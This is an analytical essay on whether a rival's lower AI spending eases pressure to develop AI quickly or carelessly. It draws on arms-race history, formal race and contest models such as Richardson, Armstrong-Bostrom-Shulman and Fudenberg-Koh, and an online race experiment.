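# Does lower spending by a rival reduce the pressure to develop AI quickly?

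## How a rival's spending is supposed to speed up AI development

The "AI race" is the competition between the United States and China, and between the companies based there, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. People who want AI built quickly often give the foreign rival as their reason. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives some examples. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most mental work at least as well as people do. President Donald Trump insisted in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", within days of a call by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, for the industry to pace itself.

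If the rival is the real reason for the hurry, a rival that spends less ought to make it easier to slow down. That inference rests on a chain of cause and effect with five links:

1. A rival spends heavily on AI.
2. The spending gives the rival more capable AI.
3. The other side sees this happening.
4. The other side feels threatened.
5. The other side develops AI faster, and with less care.

Pace, meaning how fast developers advance what AI can do, is a separate outcome from care, meaning the time and resources they give to making a system safe before training it further or using it. The two often trade off because testing takes time, but a programme can be both slow and careless. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) gives the example of the American F-35 fighter, which went into production before its first test flight and still took 25 years to get from conception to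 operational use. A government facing a weaker rival might therefore slow down without taking more care, or take more care over some steps while progress elsewhere continues.

### A spending cut, link by link

Avala and Borne are two invented states. Avala spends 100 units a year on AI and Borne spends 80. Officials in Avala expect their own companies to build a powerful system in 18 months and Borne's to build it in 24, which gives Avala a six-month lead. Avala's engineers want four months to test and repair each new system before they build on it, but they get one because everybody is worried about Borne. Then Borne halves its spending to 40 units.

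A cut by Borne can reduce the pressure on Avala only if Borne's total support for AI falls. Borne's finance ministry may have closed a research programme while its state banks lent the same sum to firms building data centres. In that case Borne's effort has not shrunk, and Avala has no reason to slow down.

Suppose the cut is real and delays Borne's date from 24 months to 36. Avala's lead then triples to 18 months, which seems to leave time for the four-month tests. But Borne's laboratories may make much of their progress cheaply by following a leader closely, for example by learning from its models and published methods. In that case the date might slip by only one month, and the lead would grow from six months to seven. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, describes a consistent pattern in which open models close the gap to the leading ones within months, and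 identifies this as the main way second-tier states get access to advanced AI. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, gives more weight to compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. In a RAND collection, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he expects compute to remain a key differentiator, though he adds that better algorithms get more out of the same machines. A cut should therefore slow Borne down, but nobody can tell from the budget by how many months.

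Avala also has to notice its rival's spending, which is hard to do in AI. Analysts can count missiles, but the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out that the AI progress that matters is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Brundage is again more hopeful. He points out that a handful of firms supply the advanced chips, that big data centres require visible construction and a lot of power, and that governments and companies already make informed estimates of how much compute others have. He concedes that a country can operate a data centre on someone else's territory, and that outsiders struggle to tell what a machine is doing.

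Avala therefore reacts to a spending signal, which is whatever it believes about Borne's spending, true or not. If Avala's intelligence service finds 40 units of spending and assumes that another 40 are hidden, Avala will react as if Borne had made no cut.

An announcement by Borne would not necessarily help. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a related problem, how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that a public promise is convincing only if even an aggressive state would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Otherwise, an aggressive state could feign restraint until it was strong enough to break the promise. Governments and their aims also change. By this standard, a budget cut is a rather weak signal, since next year's budget can reverse it. Abandoning a half-built data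 centre would be a better signal.

Even a cut that Avala sees and believes may not make it feel safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis described a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own security leave others less secure. By that logic, a smaller effort by Borne should frighten Avala less. How much less depends on the prize, meaning how much more a side gains if it finishes first than if its rival does. If Avala's leaders think the winner will dominate the loser permanently, they will still feel threatened by a rival 36 months from the goal. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that for stability, the actual rate of progress towards AGI matters less than what decision-makers believe and expect about it. A third contributor, James Fearon, argues that AGI would not overturn nuclear deterrence, so there is less reason to take extreme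 measures out of fear that China will get there first. If he persuaded Washington, it would feel less threatened even if Chinese spending stayed the same.

Finally, Avala has to use the extra time for something other than getting further ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued optimistically in 2024 that a healthy lead would allow the United States to "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed the government would want to do this, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligent system would be aligned, meaning that it would pursue the aims its makers intended. Avala might equally use its 18 months to make its lead impossible to close. In formal models of races, the outcome depends largely on which of these choices benefits the leader more.

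### Whether this is an arms race

People who call the competition an arms race assume that each side is reacting to the other, because an arms race, as the term is used here, means that two or more states are raising their military effort abnormally fast in response to each other. Michael Wallace gave a stricter definition in a 1979 article, which Scharre quotes. At least two states must show abnormal growth in military spending at the same time, and the growth must come from the competition rather than from unrelated domestic forces. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25. Other scholars set different thresholds, and some give no number.

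Scharre wrote in 2021 that the United States and China arguably met the conditions on comparable capabilities and interdependent policies but did not meet the one on spending. He cited a Bloomberg Government estimate of $5 billion for AI-related defence research and development in the United States in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of a defence budget of more than $700 billion.

Wallace's test concerns growth in defence spending, whereas 0.7 per cent is AI's share of the Pentagon's budget. The conclusion still holds, because if the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in a single year, that alone would have raised the whole defence budget by only about 0.7 per cent. In an arms race, spending grows at least five percentage points faster than normal.

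Still, that judgement applies only to the time it was made. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), once drones had proved decisive in Ukraine, militaries elsewhere moved money into autonomous systems, counter-drone defences and AI for command and control. Moving money within a budget doesn't expand it, so Wallace's test might still give a negative result today. But the $5 billion figure is no guide to current military spending on AI.

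Scharre worried that even without an arms race, the mere perception of one would lead militaries to skimp on testing. His main illustration is the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager blamed the need to meet a funding deadline. This pressure was domestic, so lower Russian or Chinese spending would not have relieved it.

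### Whose money it is

"China's AI spending" or "America's AI spending" can mean at least three things, and different people control each.

Government research money pays for university work, public laboratories and national computing facilities. In most countries, legislatures and science ministries set these budgets, and in China provincial and city governments add a good deal more. The research tends to take a long time to produce usable systems, so a cut may not affect AI capabilities for years.

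Military AI budgets pay for weapons, intelligence tools, and command and control. Defence ministries plan them within totals that political leaders set, and in the United States, Congress has to approve the money. A cut to these budgets would most directly affect what a rival could do in a war, but outsiders will have trouble detecting it. Scharre notes that nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships or ballistic missiles. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also RAND contributors, argue that civilian and military uses of AI are nearly indistinguishable from outside. A state could cut its military AI budget and buy the same capability from a company.

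Company capital expenditure is spending on lasting assets, which for AI are mainly data centres and chips. Executives and boards decide how much to spend, and they need money from revenue, shareholders or lenders to do it. Governments can encourage this spending with subsidies and quick permits, or restrain it, but in the United States they do not set the amount.

Private money dwarfs the military sums. Patell and Guest mention Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. By comparison, *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) gives $109.1 billion for American private investment in AI in 2024, nearly twelve times the Chinese figure. (Private investment is money that investors put into AI companies, so it is not the same as capital expenditure either.)

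Mistaking a company's spending for a state's can itself make a rival feel threatened. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted when AlphaGo, a program made by the Google-affiliated company DeepMind, beat the best human players of the board game Go. The analysts consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power. Beijing may therefore see an American firm's spending to please its customers as a state's preparation for a contest, and cuts to the Pentagon's own AI budget would not correct that impression.

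### Companies racing each other

An alternative explanation for the rush to develop AI is that American companies are competing with one another for customers and investors, which they would do even if there were no foreign labs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the race to AGI as being, in practice, between mostly American companies.

Some of the best evidence that competition makes developers less careful comes from these companies. Brundage reports that in 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months. He accepts that more mature safety procedures explain part of the change, but argues that they can't explain all of it, because companies would then have been catching more of the known faults before release, and they were not. The safety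 policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, he points out, also each left room to relax safeguards if other developers did so, and an American competitor can trigger such a clause as easily as a Chinese one.

The invented case changes considerably if Avala has two AI companies about three weeks apart, with either one ahead at any given time. Borne's spending cut adds a year to Avala's national lead but gives neither company an advantage over the other. A company that spends four months on testing therefore still loses its customers.

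One explanation for why executives talk about China so much is that it helps their companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the race argument through newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the merging of economic and national-security aims a critical asset for American AI firms, because it wins them government patronage. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) found that industry witnesses at the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024 linked unfettered development to the protection of American values, and that a number of senators adopted the argument. Rendall and colleagues go further and doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence at all, based on its public statements and actions.

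All this shows a motive, but a claim made with a motive can still be true, and officials also seem to have meant it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes two Axios journalists who wrote that President Biden's senior officials raised ethics, misinformation and job losses, but were strikingly frank in private that they judged every move by whether it would keep China from getting there first.

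The two explanations are compatible. Competition between companies may drive the pace of AI development, while fear of China keeps the government from slowing it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents the effect of this fear on policy. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, wanted to beat China by outracing it in innovation and not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". If both explanations are right, a fall in Chinese spending would leave the companies' pace largely unchanged, but it might make safety rules easier to pass and so make development more careful.

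### What to ask of each case

In several historical cases, a rival's effort fell or turned out to be smaller than people had feared, and the same questions apply to each. Did the rival's effort really fall, and which kind of spending was it? Did the other side see the fall and believe it, and how soon? Did the rival's capability also fall, or did the rival maintain it by other means? Did the other side then slow down, take more care, or both? Was it also under pressure from companies, military services, legislators with factories in their districts, or a third country?

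A before-and-after comparison can mislead in both directions. If Borne cuts spending and Avala slows down, Avala may have run short of money. If Borne cuts spending and Avala carries on, fear of Borne could still be the cause, because Avala's officials may have missed the cut, disbelieved it, or thought the remaining 40 units dangerous enough. Stronger evidence would be a case in which officials knew Borne had fallen back, privately felt safer, and carried on anyway, which would suggest that something other than fear was driving them. Identifying such a case requires records of what officials said to each other at the time, and governments usually release those only decades later.

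## What formal models predict when a rival spends less

The best-known mathematical model of an arms race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist, who tried it on European military budgets from the years before the First World War. His equation describes how quickly one state changes its spending:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here x is the state's own military spending and y is its rival's. The term ky stands for fear, since the state adds to its budget faster when the rival spends more. The term −ax stands for the burden of paying for arms, which grows with the budget and pushes it down. The term g covers every motive unrelated to the rival's spending. Richardson had old grievances between states in mind, but a legislator who wants to keep a shipyard open, or a company that wants customers, would have the same effect in the equation.

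The state's spending, x, stops changing when the three terms cancel out, at x = (ky + g)/a. If a = 0.5, k = 0.2 and g = 20, and the rival's spending, y, is 100 every year, the state's spending settles at (20 + 20)/0.5 = 80. If the rival halves its spending to 50 and keeps it there, the state's spending settles at (10 + 20)/0.5 = 60.

So when the rival cuts by half, the state cuts by only a quarter, because g would keep its spending at 40 even if the rival disarmed completely. If g were zero, the state would have halved its spending too, from 40 to 20. Predicting the effect of a rival's cut therefore requires knowing how much of the state's present spending comes from g, which can't be worked out from the size of the budget. The adjustment also takes time. With these numbers, and time measured in years, one year after the cut the state would still be spending 72, and after five years it would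 be spending 62.

In the full model the rival follows an equation of the same form, so each side reacts to the other's reaction. With the numbers above for both states, each settles at about 67. If one of them cuts its budget for a single year but its motives stay the same, both gradually return to 67. But if its g falls from 20 to zero, perhaps because a new government drops a territorial claim, its own spending settles at 19 and the other state's at 48.

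When fear outweighs the burden on both sides (k greater than a), a single cut can have a lasting effect. Let a = 0.5, k = 0.6 and g = −10, where the negative g means that the two states feel some goodwill towards each other. If both spend 110, both will keep raising their budgets without limit. If one cuts to 80, it will rebuild a little at first while the other comes down, and then both will decline, because the cut brought their combined spending to 190, below the tipping point of 200.

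There is some evidence for Richardson's model. According to *Lewis F Richardson*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, the economist Ron Smith finds it plausible for hostile neighbours and notes that models of this kind describe the military spending of countries such as India and Pakistan well. But neighbours with a disputed border can go on matching each other's spending for decades, while people who talk about an AI race usually expect somebody to win it. Richardson's equation does not include a point at which one side wins.

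### A contest for a prize

In a simple model of a race with a prize, each side chooses how much effort to make, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effort, x/(x + y). If the prize is worth 100 and each unit of effort costs 1, a side can expect to gain 100x/(x + y) − x. One more unit of effort adds 100y/(x + y)² to its expected winnings, so it should keep adding effort until that amount has fallen to 1. Solving for x gives its best response, meaning the level of effort that serves it best given what the other side does:

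x = √(100y) − y

| Rival's effort (y) | Best response (x) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 9 | 21 | 70% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 36 | 24 | 40% |
| 64 | 16 | 20% |
| 81 | 9 | 10% |

If the rival cuts its effort from 25 to 9, the best response falls only from 25 to 21. The side now ahead eases off a little because more effort adds less to an already good chance of winning. It can't ease off much, because even a weak rival could win if the leader stopped trying. The leader can save a lot of effort only if the rival's effort falls close to zero.

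A cut from 64 to 36 has the opposite effect, raising the best response from 16 to 24. Against a rival making an effort of 64, the laggard had a 20 per cent chance of winning, and improving that chance would have taken more effort than it was worth. Against an effort of 36, trying harder is worthwhile. So if the United States is ahead of China in AI, this model predicts that lower Chinese spending would lead the United States to reduce its effort slightly, while lower American spending would lead China to increase its effort.

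Those predictions depend on how large the prize is compared with the rival's spending. A government's best response is highest when the rival's effort equals a quarter of the prize. If the government decides that the prize is worth 400 rather than 100, the rival's cut from 64 to 36 lowers the government's best response from 96 to 84, whereas the same cut raised it when the prize was worth 100. The government also makes several times as much effort at the higher valuation, whether or not the rival cuts. A change in what leaders believe about the prize can therefore matter much more than a change in the rival's budget.

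So far the rival's effort has been a given, but rivals usually cut back for a reason. Suppose each unit of effort starts to cost the rival twice as much, for example because it has to buy its chips through smugglers. Once both sides adjust, the rival's effort falls from 25 to 11 and the other side's from 25 to 22. Because the rival now pays double for each unit, its spending falls only to 22, or by about a tenth, and an observer who looked only at its budget would miss that its effort had more than halved.

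### What a lead buys when racing is dangerous

In the contest, effort costs money but carries no risk of disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams that can get ahead by skimping on safety. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI works safely equals the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

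A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity (e), up to the maximum of 1. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level s. The second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s minus the lead, because each unit of safety it gives up makes up for one unit of missing capability. Winning that way is worth at most s minus the lead to the second team, compared with s(1 − e) for letting the leader win. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no more than the lead divided by e, so the leader can choose a safety level that high, but no higher, without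 being overtaken.

With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the second team falls back and the lead doubles to 0.6, the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. Halving the enmity while leaving the lead at 0.3 would also reduce it to 40 per cent. With both changes, the leader would take full precautions, and a larger lead would make no further difference.

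This is the best theoretical support for the idea that developers can take more care when a rival is weaker. But only the lead over the second-place team matters, and for an American AI company that team may be another American company. The model also doesn't address the pace of development, because teams in it cannot choose how much capability to build.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of capabilities generally makes a race more dangerous. Take two teams with enmity at 1, each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 2. Their formulas put the chance of disaster at zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own, at 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and at 42 per cent if both know everything. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains little on average by cutting a corner. A team that can see a competitor just behind it has a much stronger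 reason to. (Where both enmity and the importance of capability are low, full knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only about itself.)

That result averages over close races and lopsided ones, so it doesn't mean that good news about a rival is harmful. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 2, teams that know nothing choose a safety level of 0.5. A leader that learns it is ahead by 0.7 raises its level to 0.7, while one that learns it is ahead by only 0.2 lowers its level to 0.2. Accurate news of a large spending cut by a rival would therefore make a leader in this model more careful.

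### When the leader pauses and the laggard doesn't

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to pause or to race towards superintelligence. A state that pauses is less likely to get there first, though it still can, and its system is completely safe. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. If the winner keeps control, it receives a payoff of 1 and the other state receives less, depending on how large the winner's advantage is. If the winner loses control, both states lose C, which can be larger than anything a state could gain by winning.

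An outcome is stable if neither state could do better by changing its own choice. Which outcomes are stable depends on C, on the winner's advantage, on how far apart the states are, and on how uncertain the technology is. Roussel and colleagues describe four possibilities:

- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause, because each fears a loss of control more than it wants to win.
- **Preemption:** both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than a loss of control.
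- **Trust:** both states would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, because it is frightened of losing control and likely to win anyway. The laggard races, because this is its chance to catch up.

Their formulas show what happens as a laggard falls further behind. Suppose the winner takes everything, a loss of control is twice as bad as a safe win is good (C = 2), and there is little uncertainty about the technology (0.1 on their measure). Racing while the other state pauses is then worth as much as 0.15 units of extra capability.

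If the two states are level, the outcome is Trust, and they may manage to pause together. If the laggard falls 0.1 behind, the outcome becomes Preemption. The laggard races because it would now overtake a paused leader, so the leader has to race as well. If the laggard falls 0.2 behind, it can no longer overtake a paused leader by racing, so the leader can pause and still win 62 per cent of the time. The laggard races anyway, because that raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. This outcome is Subversion, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when both race.

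In this example, a small fall in the laggard's capability rules out a joint pause, and a larger fall makes the leader pause alone. If C were 4 instead of 2, a laggard 0.2 behind would pause too. The laggard's behaviour depends on how much it fears losing control. Once the gap is large, the leader's behaviour depends mostly on the size of the gap.

Roussel and colleagues point out that they treat the competition as a single decision, whereas real states can change course. They also treat each state as one actor with one set of interests, which leaves out competition between companies. They based the 15 per cent figure on surveys of AI researchers, and their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

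### Racing and pacing over time

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can set their speed anywhere between a standstill and full speed, and change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, also advances, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, but only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls as its rival's capability grows.

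Fudenberg and Koh identify two main equilibria, or patterns of behaviour that neither firm would gain by abandoning on its own. In the racing equilibrium, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up. The leader stops to let it, sometimes after a last burst of progress, provided that safety isn't too far behind. Once level, the firms advance together at the speed of the safety threshold.

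Racing is the only equilibrium if disaster is unlikely enough, pacing is the only one if it is likely enough, and both are possible in between. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the threshold advances at half of full speed, and the boundaries are disaster rates of 0.5 and 1. With the rate set at 0.9 and one firm slightly ahead, that firm earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slows down and its rival never does, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. If the rival will slow down too once it has caught up, the same slowdown begins permanent safety. At this middle level of danger, then, what a firm expects its rival to do later matters more than the rival's speed today.

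A rival that has stopped because it ran out of money is a different case, because its collapse could end the other firm's restraint. This example keeps the same profit formula and discounting, and sets the disaster rate at a constant 0.9 whenever capability is above the threshold. Two active firms each get 0.40 from pacing and 0.34 from racing, so they have a good reason to pace together. If one firm has stopped for good, the other gets 0.50 from pacing and 0.53 from racing, so it races. It held back before because its rival would have sped up in reply and cut into its profits, which a stopped rival can't do.

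In this model, a follower has a reason not to slow down. If it falls further behind, the leader would give up more profit by letting it catch up, and so would be less willing to wait.

Pacing is harder when firms can hide their capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms whose new systems stay secret until they deploy them after a fixed delay. If safety advances at half of full speed, a firm that secretly races for a year gains a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress. Its rival can start racing when it finds out, but that doesn't erase the lead. At a middle level of danger, firms therefore keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR track the capabilities of their unreleased models. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

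### One company's restraint in numbers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that each choose what share of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. A company that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Each company also has a stake, the value it keeps whether or not it wins. A catastrophe at any company would wipe out all three, but each takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The model does not cover restraint between countries, which Gan discusses in a separate paper.

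If N companies start out level and one slows down, Gan finds that the others also slow down when the prize divided by the stake is greater than N(N − 2), and speed up when it is smaller. This threshold is 8 for four companies, 3 for three, and zero for two, so a company with a single, equally matched competitor slows down in response however small the prize is.

The condition comes from two effects. When one company slows down, its rivals become more likely to win. A head start changes a company's chance of winning most when that chance is near one half. Two evenly matched companies each start at one half, so a move in either direction makes speed less rewarding. Three evenly matched companies each start at one third, and when one slows down, the other two move towards one half, so speed becomes more rewarding for them. But a company with a better chance of winning also has more to lose in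 a catastrophe, and any further gain is smaller relative to what it already expects. This second effect is stronger when the prize is larger.

Gan's appendix extends the condition to unevenly matched companies. A company with probability p of winning the prize speeds up when a competitor slows if stake × (1 − 2p) exceeds prize × p². If the prize is three times the stake, any company with less than a one-in-three chance of winning speeds up. The two-company result therefore holds only while the companies are fairly evenly matched. A clear laggard speeds up when the leader slows, and a leader slows when the laggard does, as in the simple contest.

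Gan's main example has three companies and a prize three times the stake, which is exactly on the boundary, so a small slowdown by one company has no effect on the others, but a large one does because it lifts their chances of winning above one third. At the start, all three spend 50 per cent of their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. The table compares restraint by one company with a common rule that holds all three to the same share.

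| Restrained company's research share | Other companies' research share | Chance of catastrophe, one company restrained | Chance of catastrophe, common rule | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, one company almost stops, and the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent. By Gan's formulas, this cut delays their arrival by only about two months, from 18 months to 20, because their stock of compute keeps growing in the meantime. Most of the fall in risk comes from the restrained company itself. If the other two had not reacted, the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen from 75 to about 61 per cent. Their reaction accounts for the remaining four points. The restrained company also cuts its own chance of winning the prize from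 one in three to about one in a hundred.

Gan also finds that companies can offset some of the benefit of extra safety spending by speeding up research. If a rule made all companies spend 25 per cent of their compute on safety instead of 5 per cent, they would raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if they also faced a common limit on research.

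These numbers illustrate a scenario and do not estimate real risks. Gan took the 75 per cent figure and the 18-month timetable from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the size of the prize. The model sets the rewards for arriving early at whatever level makes the companies choose 50 per cent in the first place. The finding that one company's restraint achieves far less than a common rule is more informative than any of the percentages.

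### Where the models agree and where they don't

In every model, a fall in the rival's budget matters only if it changes the fear that the budget causes, the rival's share of the total effort, its capability or its speed. Only Richardson's model and the contest model include spending. The other models therefore predict no change in anyone's behaviour if a state cuts its AI budget but keeps up by copying a leader.

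The models with a winner also all predict that a smaller prize reduces the pressure. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman represent the size of the prize as enmity, and Roussel and colleagues as the winner's advantage. In Gan's model the prize starts as half of the companies' total value. Reducing it to a quarter lowers all three companies' research share from 50 to about 8 per cent. That is a much bigger effect than one company's near-total stop has on the other two. A government that wanted its rival to slow down might achieve more by convincing it that it could survive coming second than by cutting its own budget.

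The models differ most on what a developer would do with no rival. In Gan's model, a single company takes 69 months to make the progress that three racing companies make in 18. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm whose rival has stopped may still go at full speed. Gan leaves out the revenue companies earn along the way, so without a contest they have little reason to hurry. Fudenberg and Koh assume that better AI earns more at every moment, the kind of motive Richardson put into g. Real AI companies do earn more from better AI, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption looks closer to the truth. Under that assumption, a rival's retreat is less likely to slow anyone down.

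The models also disagree about how a lead affects the leader. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a bigger lead makes the leader more careful, because it can give up some of its advantage for safety and still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a bigger lead can make the leader less willing to pause, because nobody wins outright and a lead is worth money for as long as it lasts. Which model applies to AI depends on whether the race has a finishing line, after which a lead is no longer worth defending.

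The two models also seem to have opposite implications for secrecy. Knowing about a rival usually adds to the danger in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where teams choose their safety level once and can use the knowledge only to cut corners when the race is close. It helps firms to pace themselves in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where they keep watching each other and can punish one that breaks away. Visible spending is therefore more useful to rivals that have an arrangement to protect than to rivals without one.

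All the models in which players make choices assume that each player correctly works out its best response and carries it out, which real players may not do.

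## Experiments on how people behave in a race

Experiments can show whether people slow down when a rival does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the one closest to an AI race. The researchers paired people online and told each to act as a company competing with another for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose either a Safe move, which took them 1 step forward, or an Unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps.

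Unsafe moves also paid more immediately. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 unit of experimental money each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

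Unsafe moves carried the risk of a setback, which would wipe out everything a player had earned in the race. Only a player who won or tied faced this risk. It equalled the share of that player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by the maximum risk for their group, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The table shows three rounds for two invented players, Ana and Ben.

| Round | Ana's move | Ben's move | Ana's total steps | Ben's total steps | Ana's total earnings | Ben's total earnings |
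|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.5 | 3 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the maximum risk is 60 per cent, both players choose Safe in round 4, and round 5 turns out to be the last. If both choose Safe again, they tie, and each has 57 units with a 24 per cent risk of losing them, which is worth 43 on average. If Ana chooses Unsafe instead, she wins by half a step and has 108.4 units with a 36 per cent risk, which is worth 69. A single Unsafe move can therefore greatly raise a player's expected payoff. But if the maximum risk is 90 per cent and both players always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 7 units, compared with 59 if both always choose Safe.

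### What made people choose Unsafe

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected participants to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected participants' taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to affect how often participants chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels.

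The figure was 64 per cent in the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which the researchers added later. In that group, 67 of the 97 members were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60 per cent group, so the lower risk may not explain the whole difference.

The results relevant to a rival's slowdown come from unplanned analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The researchers estimated how each circumstance changed the odds that a player would choose Unsafe rather than Safe. The opponent's last move mattered most. If it was Unsafe, the odds were 1.8 times as high as if it was Safe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). For example, a player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the opponent would have a 65 per cent chance after an Unsafe one.

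The evidence on race position is weaker, and the paper's title somewhat overstates it. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). If the analysis leaves out the player's first-round move, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). The effect also disappears when the player's own last move was Unsafe. In a simpler analysis, which gives a lead the same effect whatever the last moves were, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. The effect of a lead is hard to isolate, partly because a player can get ahead only by playing Unsafe more often than the opponent, so the leaders tend to be the people who were most willing to play Unsafe to begin with.

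There are also reasons for caution about the opponent's influence. In the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, that influence just misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance (p = 0.057), as does race position (p = 0.064). That regression allows each pair its own general tendency to play Unsafe, so some of the apparent copying may come from pairs that settled into a shared habit. The researchers warn that their estimates describe associations and do not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

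### If one player slows down

If the copying is real, restraint should spread as well as recklessness. Take two players who have both been playing Unsafe, and suppose that one switches to Safe. By the coefficients in the fullest analysis, the other's odds of playing Unsafe in the next round fall to a little over a third of what they would have been. If the chance had been 70 per cent, it would drop to about 46 per cent. (Part of that estimate rests on a coefficient that is not significant at the 5 per cent level.)

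The slowdown may also have to last more than one round. Fernández Domingos and Han explain their results with a model in which some players copy the opponent's previous move. If two such players are both playing Unsafe and one plays Safe just once, they will alternate from then on, with one playing Safe and the other Unsafe in each round. If that player instead plays Safe for two rounds in a row, both will play Safe for the rest of the race.

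A rival that spends less may not behave like the Safe player. In this game the slower move is always the more careful one, so we can't tell whether participants were responding to the opponent's speed or its caution. A country with a shrinking AI budget might move more slowly and also skip more tests in the hope of keeping up, but players in the game can't choose to be both slower and less careful. The game also has no budgets. Every participant faced an equally equipped opponent throughout, and no group had a weaker rival or no rival at all.

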